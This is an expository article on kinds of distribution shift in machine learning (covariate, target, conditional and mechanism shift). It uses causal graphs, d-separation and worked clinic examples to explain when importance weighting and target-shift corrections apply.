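# Kinds of distribution shift and their causes: when importance weighting and target-shift correction work

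## Background: joint distributions, causal graphs and the data available

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or to patients in another city. If the two populations differ, accuracy on the old data can be a poor guide to accuracy on the new. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, because any correction relies on that part. Many now use causal graphs to judge which part is likely to stay the same.

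Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a typical case. In August a team trains a model to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, but the clinic does not know the current rate of pneumonia or whether the predictions are still accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, since a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate the chance of pneumonia in doubtful cases. The clinic has plenty of new X-rays but no new diagnoses.

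### Risk, and what the data reveal

Let X be the input, meaning whatever the model receives (an X-ray, a list of symptoms), and let Y be the label, meaning what it predicts. The training distribution P is the joint probability distribution of X and Y in the setting that supplied the labelled examples. The deployment distribution Q is the joint distribution in the setting where people use the model. A model f turns an input x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and true label, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its average loss:

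risk of f under P = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y).

For continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral. Replacing P with Q gives the risk in deployment, which is the risk users care about.

Nobody knows P or Q in full, so neither risk can be computed exactly. Training usually minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over n labelled examples from P. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress that the standard theorems linking empirical risk to risk assume that all the data, past and future, come independently from one distribution. Evaluation on a held-out test set relies on the same assumption. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) calculate that about 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95%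 confidence. But if those examples come from P, they only estimate the error rate under P, and collecting more of them would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rate under Q.

The usual setting adds a sample of inputs from Q without their labels. In medicine, for example, symptoms are recorded at once, but confirming a diagnosis takes time and money. With enough data, we can learn all of P from the labelled examples, but only Q(X), the distribution of inputs in deployment, from the unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues show how little we can learn from Q(X) with an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the photographs stay the same. Q(X) then equals P(X), but a classifier that was always right is now always wrong. Some researchers assume that a small labelled sample from Q is also available, as Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) do in *How Useful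 is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*

### One joint distribution, two factorisations

Lipton and colleagues also consider a pneumonia model whose only feature is whether the patient has a cough. To illustrate with invented numbers, let Y indicate whether a patient has a disease and X whether the patient has a cough. The disease has a prevalence of 10% in the training distribution, and 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients cough. Multiplying these cough rates by the proportions of ill and healthy patients gives the joint distribution.

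| | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Healthy | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The column totals show that P(cough) = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of disease for each kind of patient:

P(ill | cough) = P(cough | ill) · P(ill) / P(cough) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308

P(ill | no cough) = 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027

A cough roughly triples the probability of disease, but more than two in three coughing patients are still healthy. If every error has a loss of 1, the best rule is therefore to call everyone healthy, with a risk of 0.10. Calling the coughing patients ill has a risk of 0.20 (0.18 from false alarms and 0.02 from missed cases). If the loss for a missed case is five times that for a false alarm, going by the cough becomes the better rule, with a risk of 0.28 compared with 0.50 for calling everyone healthy.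 A clinic that knows P(Y|X) can work out the best rule for any choice of losses, which is why so much of the theory concerns that conditional distribution.

There are two ways to write the joint distribution as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The top left cell of the table, for example, is 0.26 × 0.308 and also 0.10 × 0.80, both of which come to 0.08. Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(X) gives Bayes' rule. Both factorisations hold for every joint distribution, including Q, whichever of X and Y causes the other. Probability theory therefore gives no reason to expect any particular one of the four factors to be the same in training and deployment.

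The table's four cells sum to one, so three numbers determine it. In deployment, the unlabelled inputs supply only one, the share of patients who cough. An analyst who assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same (covariate shift) can take the other two, 0.308 and 0.027, from the training data. An analyst who assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same (target shift) can take 0.80 and 0.20 instead. The two completed tables generally differ, and the unlabelled data can seldom show which assumption holds, because any share of coughing patients between 20% and 80% is compatible with both.

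### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

Knowing what causes what can favour one assumption over the other. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. Here the disease causes the cough, so the graph is Y → X. The mechanism of a variable is its conditional distribution given its direct causes, so the cough's mechanism is P(X|Y). The disease is a root variable, meaning it has no causes in the graph, so its mechanism is its prevalence, P(Y). *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes changes in the distribution of a root variable from changes in how an effect depends on its causes. The term "mechanism shift" is best kept for the second kind of change.

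Multiplying the mechanisms together gives P(Y) · P(X|Y), which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call the causal factorisation. The same method works for any number of variables, as long as no unrecorded variable affects two or more of them.

Structural equations describe the same system as a procedure. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. If U and V are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the value 1 means "ill" or "coughing", these two lines reproduce the table:

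Y := 1 if U < 0.10, otherwise 0

X := 1 if V < 0.20 + 0.60 · Y, otherwise 0

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose every patient takes a perfect cough suppressant. The second line becomes X := 0, but the first line still applies, so 10% of patients are still ill. This is written P(ill | do(no cough)) = 0.10. Without the suppressant, the probability of illness among patients who don't cough is P(ill | no cough) = 0.027.

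The table alone cannot reveal which way the arrow points. Consider a world in which coughing causes the disease:

X := 1 if V < 0.26, otherwise 0

Y := 1 if U < 0.027 + 0.281 · X, otherwise 0

Apart from rounding, these lines produce the same table, yet in this world the suppressant would cut the disease rate to 2.7%. With three or more variables, patterns of conditional independence can rule out some graphs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) note in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that with only two variables there are no such patterns to test. The causal direction must then come from background knowledge, as it does from medicine for diseases and coughs, or from an assumption about the form of the equations. One such assumption is that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. Outside a few special cases, such as a linear function with Gaussian noise,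 data can fit that form in at most one direction.

The causal factorisation matters for prediction because of the independence of mechanisms, the idea that a change in one mechanism gives no reason to expect a change in another. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes will probably differ between the countries, but the distribution of temperature given altitude should be similar, since the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude given temperature may not be similar, because it also depends on where the stations stand. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) makes the same point for medicine, stating that if P(cause) and P(effect | cause) vary independently, then P(effect) and P(cause | effect) depend on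 each other.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) puts the argument in terms of what an experimenter can easily do. In its example, a child chooses start positions (the cause) and a light barrier takes the measurement (the effect). Replacing the child changes the distribution of the cause, and moving the light barrier changes how the effect depends on the cause. Changing the distribution of the effect while keeping P(cause | effect) fixed would require doing both and tuning the changes to match, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

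This supports an expectation but falls well short of proving it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesize, more strongly, that small changes in a distribution usually involve only a few mechanisms. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that in healthcare several components of P(X, Y) change together more often than not. Both could be right. If an unrecorded common cause of X and Y becomes more frequent, only one mechanism has changed, but P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change.

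### Conditional independence and the domain node

A causal graph also shows which variables are independent once others are known. In a chain A → B → C, or a fork A ← B → C, the variables A and C are generally dependent, and conditioning on B makes them independent. In a collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent, and conditioning on B generally makes them dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads implies that the second landed tails.

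The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set, whatever the numbers in the structural equations. The converse needs an extra assumption, faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly.

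Pearl and Bareinboim extend the graph to cover two populations. They add square nodes, called selection variables, with an arrow into every variable whose structural equation or noise distribution might differ between the populations. A single domain node D can replace these nodes, with one value for training and another for deployment. D is only an index, and Butler and colleagues put no probability distribution on it. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) also notes that such indicators need not be random.

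Leaving out an arrow from D into a variable assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. If D has an arrow into every variable, the populations may have no mechanism in common, so nothing learned in one is safe to use in the other. In the cough example, D → Y means that prevalence may differ, and D → X means that the frequency of coughing among the ill or the healthy may differ.

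Kostin and colleagues explain that if a set of inputs d-separates the label from the domain node D, the label's distribution given those inputs is the same under P and Q. The same test applies to the distribution of an input given the label. In the graph D → Y → X, the only path from D to X runs through Y, so P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). Conditioning on X cannot block the direct arrow from D to Y, so P(Y|X) may differ from Q(Y|X).

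We often cannot tell from the recorded variables where the arrows from D belong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where language proficiency has a different distribution. Proficiency does not affect the treatment or its outcome. It varies with age, which does, but neither study recorded age. New Yorkers may differ in age, or they may be the same age but have learned the language earlier in life. The recorded distributions are consistent with both explanations. The trial's result may need adjusting if the two populations differ in age, but not if they differ only in when people learn the language.

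Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the data, but this helps little. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the arrow from the domain node in the causal graph points to the recorded vital signs, and the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

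## Covariate, target and mechanism shift, defined by what stays fixed

The investigators in the sepsis example reweighted their data as if the patients had changed, but the difference was in the monitors. A change in patients and a change in monitors are different kinds of shift, and each leaves a different part of the joint distribution fixed.

### Five definitions

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the distribution of the label given the input as it was:

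Q(X) ≠ P(X) and Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X)

The typical graph for covariate shift is D → X → Y, where D is the domain node. Suppose a model predicts sunburn from a person's skin type and hours outdoors. Its makers trained it on office workers and now offer it to gardeners, who spend far longer in the sun. The distribution of inputs differs, but people with the same skin type and hours outdoors burn just as often in both groups.

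Target shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same:

Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) and Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y)

The graph for target shift is D → Y → X. In the cough example, an outbreak might triple the prevalence of the disease without changing how often ill patients or healthy patients cough. "Target" here means the label, not the deployment population, which many papers call the "target domain".

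Conditional shift is the reverse case, in which the labels are as common as before but the inputs that go with them differ:

Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X|Y) ≠ P(X|Y)

The graph is Y → X ← D. Wildfire smoke drifts over the town, say, and half of the healthy patients now cough. Generalised target shift combines an outbreak with smoke:

Q(Y) ≠ P(Y) and Q(X|Y) ≠ P(X|Y)

The graph for generalised target shift has an arrow Y → X and arrows from the domain variable D into both, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) can both change. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) separates target, conditional and generalised target shift, and uses causal background knowledge to decide which applies. It restricts how P(X|Y) can change, because without some restriction nothing would carry over from training under generalised target shift.

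The table works out what each shift does to the clinic, using the earlier invented numbers.

| | Prevalence | Ill who cough | Healthy who cough | All who cough | Coughing patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Target shift | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% | 63% |
| Conditional shift | 10% | 80% | 50% | 53% | 15% |
| Generalised target shift | 30% | 80% | 50% | 59% | 41% |

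More patients cough in every kind of deployment than in training. But compared with training, a coughing patient is twice as likely to be ill in the outbreak and half as likely in the smoke, so a clinic that sees only the rise in coughing cannot tell whether to raise or lower its predictions.

The fifth kind is a change in the label's distribution given the input:

Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X)

Many authors call mechanism shift "concept shift" or "concept drift". If X causes Y, the graph is X → Y ← D. For example, a group of gardeners might start to wear sunscreen when sunscreen use is not one of the model's inputs. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of a changed cut-off. If a label means that a measurement exceeds a cut-off, raising the cut-off turns some positive cases into negative ones without changing the inputs.

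The category "P(Y|X) changes" is too broad to guide a correction, though. P(ill | cough), in the last column of the table, changes in every row, so an outbreak, a cloud of smoke and a new habit of wearing sunscreen would all count as concept shift. Target-shift methods can correct for the outbreak but not for the other two.

The term "mechanism shift" separates these cases better if it is reserved for changes in how an effect depends on its causes. The smoke and the sunscreen are then mechanism shifts, while the outbreak and the move from office workers to gardeners only change how common the causes are. If the term also covered changes in a root cause's own distribution, it would include covariate shift and target shift, and would no longer separate these cases.

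The definitions of covariate shift and target shift can overlap. If every ill patient coughed and no healthy patient did, a rise in prevalence would leave both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) fixed, so it would meet both definitions. González and colleagues rule this out by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift. The overlap matters little in practice, since either assumption then leads to the same predictions.

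### Rival names

Target shift has the most names. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey calls it prior probability shift, after the prior probability of a label, which is its probability before anyone looks at the input. Others call it label shift, prior shift, class-prior change, class-distribution shift or global drift.

"Covariate shift" has conflicting definitions, which cause more trouble than synonyms do. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions and found that they contradict each other. Most hold P(Y|X) fixed, but one, from an earlier paper that shares a coauthor with the review (Nitesh Chawla), defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X). Another paper gives two definitions that are not equivalent.

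The review proposes definitions that depend on the causal direction. Covariate shift can occur only where X causes Y, and prior probability shift only where Y causes X. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed if X is the cause, and a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed if Y is the cause. The 2013 paper calls the second case conditional shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also considered changes in both factors, which they judged rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. The definitions in the body of their review are more reliable than its concluding list, which defines prior probability shift with P(Y|X) fixed. This contradicts the earlier definition and must be a slip.

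The definitions leave out causal direction because P(Y|X) can stay fixed even when Y causes X. For example, a clinic might train its model only on patients who agreed to a test, and coughing patients might agree more often. If agreement depends only on the cough, P(Y|X) is the same among tested patients as among all patients, even though the disease causes the cough. A correction requires the equations in the definitions to hold, and the causal graph gives reasons to believe that they do.

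Careful authors can also classify the same event differently. González and colleagues list a partly damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift, reasoning that the classes are as common as before and P(Y|X) is unchanged. But if the label causes the sensor's readings, damage would normally change P(X|Y) and make the readings less informative. P(Y|X) would then change too, which makes this conditional shift under the definitions above.

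### From independent mechanisms to an expected shift

Schölkopf and colleagues connect causal direction to these definitions using two variables, a cause C and an effect E. They assume that no unrecorded variable influences both.

Their central premise, the independence of mechanisms, is that P(C) and P(E|C) contain no information about each other. A change in one distribution is therefore no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this independence plausible for a mechanism of nature, which works the same way whatever inputs it receives. Their example is splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The genomes of two species differ, but the basic splicing machinery may be much the same, so a model that predicts splicing from the genetic sequence in one species could carry over to the other.

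In causal prediction the input is the cause. If Q(X) differs from P(X), the cause's distribution has changed, but an analyst has no reason to think P(Y|X) has changed too, and so expects covariate shift. In anticausal prediction the label is the cause. In Schölkopf and colleagues' handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. If some digits become more common, the analyst has no reason to think P(X|Y) has changed, and so expects target shift.

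The anticausal half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Unlabelled data show a change in X, and when X is the effect, a change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) could have produced it. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude directly that target shift has occurred only when the analyst already knows that P(Y) has changed. If only the inputs are available, they add a step to decide which distribution changed, which requires further assumptions, such as additive noise of a particular shape. The independence of P(Y) and P(X|Y) makes it less likely that both changed together, but it doesn't show which one did.

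Both halves have a further gap. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that Q(Y|X) equals P(Y|X) in the causal case, but independence implies only that a change in P(X) does not alter the probability of a mechanism shift. That probability may be tiny for one laboratory instrument on two successive days, and it may be large for two hospitals with different staff and equipment, whether or not their inputs differ.

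### Why P(Y|X) moves when the label is the cause

The clinic's numbers show what happens to P(Y|X) under target shift. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads:

odds of illness given a cough = odds of illness × P(cough | ill) / P(cough | healthy)

The ratio on the right depends only on the mechanism, and it equals 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 both before and during the outbreak. The prior odds of illness rise from 1:9 to 3:7. Multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 4:9 before the outbreak and 12:7 during it, or probabilities of 0.308 and 0.632. P(Y|X) combines the mechanism with the prevalence, so it changes whenever the prevalence does, unless the input already determines the label.

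González and colleagues describe a recogniser trained on handwritten decimal digits and then used on binary numbers, which contain only 0 and 1. Suppose a certain stroke is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 in training. In deployment the same stroke is certainly a 1, though people write their 1s exactly as before.

The effect is similar for continuous variables. Schölkopf and colleagues take X = Y + noise, with Y and the noise both uniform. Suppose Y lies between −1 and 1 and the noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The average of X given Y is Y, a straight line. The average of Y given X has slope 1 in the middle, but the slope falls to one half once X exceeds 0.5, because Y cannot exceed 1. The average label for an input of 1 is therefore 0.75. If Y ranges from −2 to 2 in deployment, the average label for the same input is 1. For this reason, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X|Y) first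 in anticausal problems and then using Bayes' rule to get P(Y|X).

### Testing the premise with unlabelled data

Nobody can directly observe whether a cause's distribution and a mechanism share information. But the premise has a consequence for semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. The extra inputs improve the estimate of P(X). In causal prediction, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X) if the premise is true, so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction, P(X) is a mixture of the input distributions for the different labels:

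P(X) = Σ P(y) · P(X|y), summed over all labels y

Clusters in the inputs can then suggest where one class ends and another begins. Many semi-supervised methods assume this, for instance by putting the class boundary where inputs are sparse.

In a simple noise-free case the asymmetry is exact. Let the cause C be uniform between 0 and 1, and let E = C². The density of E is 1/(2√e), so values pile up near zero, where the square function is flat. That density is identical to the slope of the inverse function √e, which means that someone who sees only values of E, and knows that C is uniform, can work out the whole relation between them. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives a measure of this shared information. For a function g that predicts one variable from another variable z with density p(z), both between 0 and 1, it is

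∫ log g′(z) · p(z) dz − ∫ log g′(z) dz

For the squaring example, the measure is 0 when we predict E from C and 0.5 when we predict C from E. It is positive in the anticausal direction for every such function except the identity. The result depends on the premise, which here means that the measure is zero in the causal direction.

Schölkopf and colleagues re-analysed results from three earlier studies to see whether real data behave this way. They sorted datasets by causal direction, and classed a dataset as anticausal if at least one input was an effect of the label or shared an unrecorded cause with it.

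The smallest of the three studies compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight benchmark datasets. Unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal datasets and made no significant difference on the only causal one. A larger study, with 26 datasets and six classifiers, tested self-training, in which a classifier labels new inputs and learns from its own labels. Self-training reduced errors on several anticausal datasets but did not significantly reduce them on the three causal ones.

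The regression results are the clearest. Before the analysis, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of 31 datasets anticausal and nine causal. Semi-supervised regression reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest value their test can produce with seven datasets), but usually improved little on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The evidence that causal problems do not benefit is weaker. It comes from 13 datasets across the three studies, and failing to detect a benefit does not show that there is none. Schölkopf and colleagues describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective and the whole analysis as preliminary.

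### Later tests on language data

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction is harder to apply to language, because people rather than laws of nature produce both variables. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) treats the variable that came first as the cause if someone produced the other from it. Summarising an article is then causal prediction. Guessing a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, since the opinion came before the text. Question answering can be either, depending on whether the people who built the dataset began with the questions or the answers.

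Jin and colleagues conducted a meta-study of published results and found that semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points across 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). These averages agree with the prediction, but the standard deviation for the causal tasks was 4.23 points, so unlabelled data changed performance considerably on some of them, for better or worse. Jin and colleagues warn of selection bias and note that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

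They also ran an experiment that controlled the causal direction. They enciphered English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever side was to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score (BLEU, from 0 to 100) by about 38 points in the anticausal direction, but by only 2 to 4 points in the causal one. Some of that gap may come from the design, because the anticausal task was to recover clean text from corrupted text, and the semi-supervised method trained the model to remove noise. The anticausal models also started from much lower scores, around 8 compared with 17 to 19 for the causal models, which left them more room to improve.

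Another test checks for shared information by comparing description lengths. If a cause and its mechanism are independent, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than describing them in the opposite order. Jin and colleagues estimated both lengths with neural networks for six sets of translations, and the causal order was shorter in five. For English sentences translated into Spanish, it took about 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse order. The exception was French translated into English. Describing the English first took fewer bits whichever of these two languages was the original, which suggests that differences between the languages can outweigh the causal direction. No accepted significance test exists for this comparison.

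All of these tests concern a single distribution. They bear on whether P(X) contains information about P(Y|X), but the argument about shift requires that the two do not change together between populations. Schölkopf and colleagues assume both claims, but evidence for one is only indirect support for the other. Jin and colleagues test the second claim only indirectly, by comparing published attempts to adapt language models to new domains with a small labelled sample. Adaptation improved performance by an average of 5.18 points across 22 causal tasks and 1.26 across 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). This fits the idea that P(Y|X) is more stable in causal problems, but a large gain could also mean that the original model had more to correct.

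In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) assume that the parameters of the cause's distribution and of the mechanism are independent, which theory cannot test. They study the excess risk, the gap between a model's risk in deployment and the lowest possible risk. Let m be the number of labelled training examples and n the number of unlabelled deployment inputs. In causal prediction with P(Y|X) fixed, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to k/m, where k is the number of parameters in P(Y|X), and does not depend on n. Under target shift, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n + k′/(n + m), where k′ is the number of parameters in P(X|Y). This is because only the deployment inputs give information about the new prevalence, while both samples help to estimate P(X|Y).

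Wu and colleagues find that in anticausal prediction the excess risk vanishes even when P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change. This result requires P(X|Y) to belong to a known family of distributions whose parameters can be determined from the unlabelled inputs alone, except possibly for which class is which. A mixture of two bell curves meets this condition. The cough example does not, because the observed share of patients who cough is a single number and cannot determine the prevalence and both cough rates.

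### A default rather than a law

An obvious objection to the premise is that some mechanisms change when the distribution of their inputs changes. Suppose a hospital opens a cardiac unit because it has begun to receive more heart-attack patients. Survival among patients with given symptoms then improves because the mix of patients changed. Jin and colleagues mention a teacher who knows the class and adjusts the questions to suit the students, and they add that some mechanisms have evolved together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that in spam and fraud, an adversary studies the classifier and changes the data to defeat it.

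In an earlier working paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that causes and mechanisms "tend to be independent"; they never presented this as a law. Defenders can also point out that each counterexample involves an additional causal link, such as the managers' response to the mix of patients. An analyst who knows of the link can add it to the graph, with arrows from the domain node into both variables, and stop expecting a simple covariate or target shift.

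This reply is reasonable, but it limits where the default is useful. An analyst must be able to explain why the source of the inputs and the mechanism are unconnected, as with altitude and temperature. In hospitals, markets and schools, people often set one with the other in mind, and the case for a correction then has to rest mostly on knowledge of the particular setting. Direct records of how the data arose help. Jin and colleagues urge builders of language datasets to record which text came first, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice.

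## Cases where the kind of shift is unclear

Even an analyst who knows how the data arose can struggle to identify the kind of shift, because it may be unclear what a label records, or the inputs may include both causes and effects of the label. Once the analyst has drawn a causal graph, d-separation shows whether the graph guarantees a fixed P(Y|X), a fixed P(X|Y), or, as with many graphs, neither.

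### Labels that the input determines

A clearly written digit leaves no doubt about which digit it is. Write g(x) for the label that goes with image x, so that P(g(x)|x) = 1. Now suppose some digits become more common, while people write each digit as before. This is target shift. In training, no digit other than g(x) ever produced the image x, so P(x|y) = 0 for every other digit y. Under target shift Q(x|y) is also 0, and Bayes' rule gives

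Q(y|x) = Q(x|y) · Q(y) / Q(x) = 0 for every y other than g(x)

The label of x is therefore still g(x) with probability 1. P(Y|X) has not changed, so the covariate-shift assumption also holds, even though the label causes the image.

The result applies only to the shared support, meaning the inputs that can occur in both training and deployment. If the deployment data contain a symbol that never appeared in training, P(Y|X) has no definite value for it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that measures of change in P(Y|X) are ill-defined outside the shared support.

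Covariate shift can also occur without target shift. As González and colleagues note, P(Y) and P(X|Y) together determine P(X), so covariate shift must change at least one of them. For example, suppose writers start to put a foot on most of their 1s. P(X|Y) changes, but every footed 1 is still a 1, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

Covariate shift is thus the weaker assumption when labels are deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues often prefer methods based on target shift, because labels are usually much simpler objects than inputs. If both assumptions hold, then

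Q(x) / P(x) = Q(g(x)) / P(g(x))

because the factor P(x|g(x)) cancels. An analyst can estimate ten ratios, one for each digit, instead of one for every possible image.

When the input almost determines the label, but not completely, P(Y|X) still changes with the label frequencies. Suppose an image is a 7 with probability 0.99 in training and otherwise a 1. If 7s become ten times rarer relative to 1s, that probability falls to 0.91, so labeling such images as 7s is wrong 9% of the time instead of 1%.

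### Labels that annotators make

People label many image datasets by looking at the pictures. One could argue that the object causes the image, which makes the task anticausal, or that the image causes the annotator's label, which makes it causal. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that someone edits the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label. An edit could change whether a dermatologist calls a mole "suspicious" by sight, so the graph is X → Y. It would not change a biopsy result, and the disease gives the mole its appearance, so for biopsy labels the graph is Y → X.

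For ordinary photographs, the kind of shift depends on whether Y means the object or the annotator's opinion of it. Suppose half the animals in the training photographs are cats and half are dogs, and one in ten photographs of each animal is too blurred to identify. In deployment, 90% of the animals are cats. If Y is the animal, the graph is D → Y → X and this is target shift. The probability that a blurred photograph shows a cat rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9 in deployment.

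If Y is the annotator's opinion, the graph is D → animal → X → Y. Conditioning on X blocks the path, so this is covariate shift. An annotator who judges only from the photograph and called half of the blurred animals cats will still do so after the shift. A model that assumes covariate shift will reproduce these labels and be wrong about the animal more often than necessary. Castro and colleagues similarly note that a model trained on such labels for scans learns to replicate the annotation process rather than predict the true anatomy. With sharp photographs, the two readings of Y agree because the image determines both the animal and the opinion.

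The kind of shift a new scanner causes also depends on this distinction. If radiologists label the images by sight, the graph is D → X → Y, which gives covariate shift. If the labels come from biopsies, it is D → X ← Y, which gives conditional shift. Labeling by sight can also lead to what Castro and colleagues call annotation shift, for example when two hospitals use different grading scales or one employs trainees. D then has an arrow into Y as well, so P(Y|X) changes, and part of the data may need relabeling.

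Some labels fit neither reading. Labels taken from radiology reports may reflect blood tests as well as the scan, so the disease can affect the label without acting through the image. If the disease becomes more common, conditioning on the image does not block every path from D to the label. An expert's visual diagnoses may also match biopsies so closely that they could serve as a proxy for the disease itself. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which graph they assume.

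### Inputs on both sides of the label

Medical models often use risk factors, which cause the disease, together with symptoms, which the disease causes. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, study this arrangement. Let C stand for the inputs that cause the label and E for those that it causes, so that the graph is D → C → Y → E. The label's distribution given both kinds of input is

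P(y|c, e) = P(y|c) · P(e|y) / Σ P(y′|c) · P(e|y′), summed over all labels y′

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how common each value of C is, so P(Y|C, E) stays fixed when only P(C) changes. This is covariate shift, even though some of the inputs are effects of the label.

To see how much the choice of inputs matters, suppose the disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Among both smokers and non-smokers, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients cough. Smokers make up a third of patients in training and two thirds in deployment, which raises the prevalence of the disease from 10% to 15%.

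| Model's inputs | Probability of illness given the inputs | Inputs among ill patients | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Fixed: 20% for smokers | Smokers rise from 67% to 89% | Covariate |
| Cough | Rises from 31% to 41% for coughing patients | Fixed: 80% cough | Target |
| Smoking and cough | Fixed: 50% for coughing smokers | Smokers rise from 67% to 89% | Covariate |

The same event can therefore be covariate shift for one model and target shift for another. The kind of shift a hospital has undergone depends on which inputs the model receives.

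The result depends on which variables D has arrows into. If D has an arrow into E, E is a collider on the path D → E ← Y, and conditioning on E opens the path. In a hypothetical example from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient's dementia will become severe within two years. One input is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. If the model is trained on data from clinics that prescribe the drug only in advanced cases, it learns that a prescription means severe dementia is near. It then raises false alarms in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the earliest signs. Butler and colleagues suggest leaving out the prescription and relying on a blood or spinal-fluid marker that prescribing policy doesn't affect.

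Mixed inputs also have an advantage, because unlabelled patient data from deployment show how symptoms (E) vary with risk factors (C), and that relation combines the mechanisms P(Y|C) and P(E|Y). Von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted both mechanisms to labelled and unlabelled data together. On synthetic data, this gave significantly lower classification error than training on the labelled data alone.

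### A hidden common cause

In the table above, smoking affects the cough only through the disease. In reality, smoke also makes smokers cough directly. This direct effect does no harm to a model that has smoking as an input, because P(Y|C, E) stays fixed. But if the cough is the only input, smoking becomes a hidden common cause, U, of the input and the label.

Suppose the disease rates and the rise in smoking are the same as before, but 90% of ill smokers and 40% of healthy smokers cough, compared with 50% of ill non-smokers and 20% of healthy non-smokers.

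| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who cough, from P(X) | 31% | 41% |
| All patients who are ill, from P(Y) | 10% | 15% |
| Ill patients who cough, from P(X\|Y) | 77% | 86% |
| Healthy patients who cough, from P(X\|Y) | 26% | 33% |
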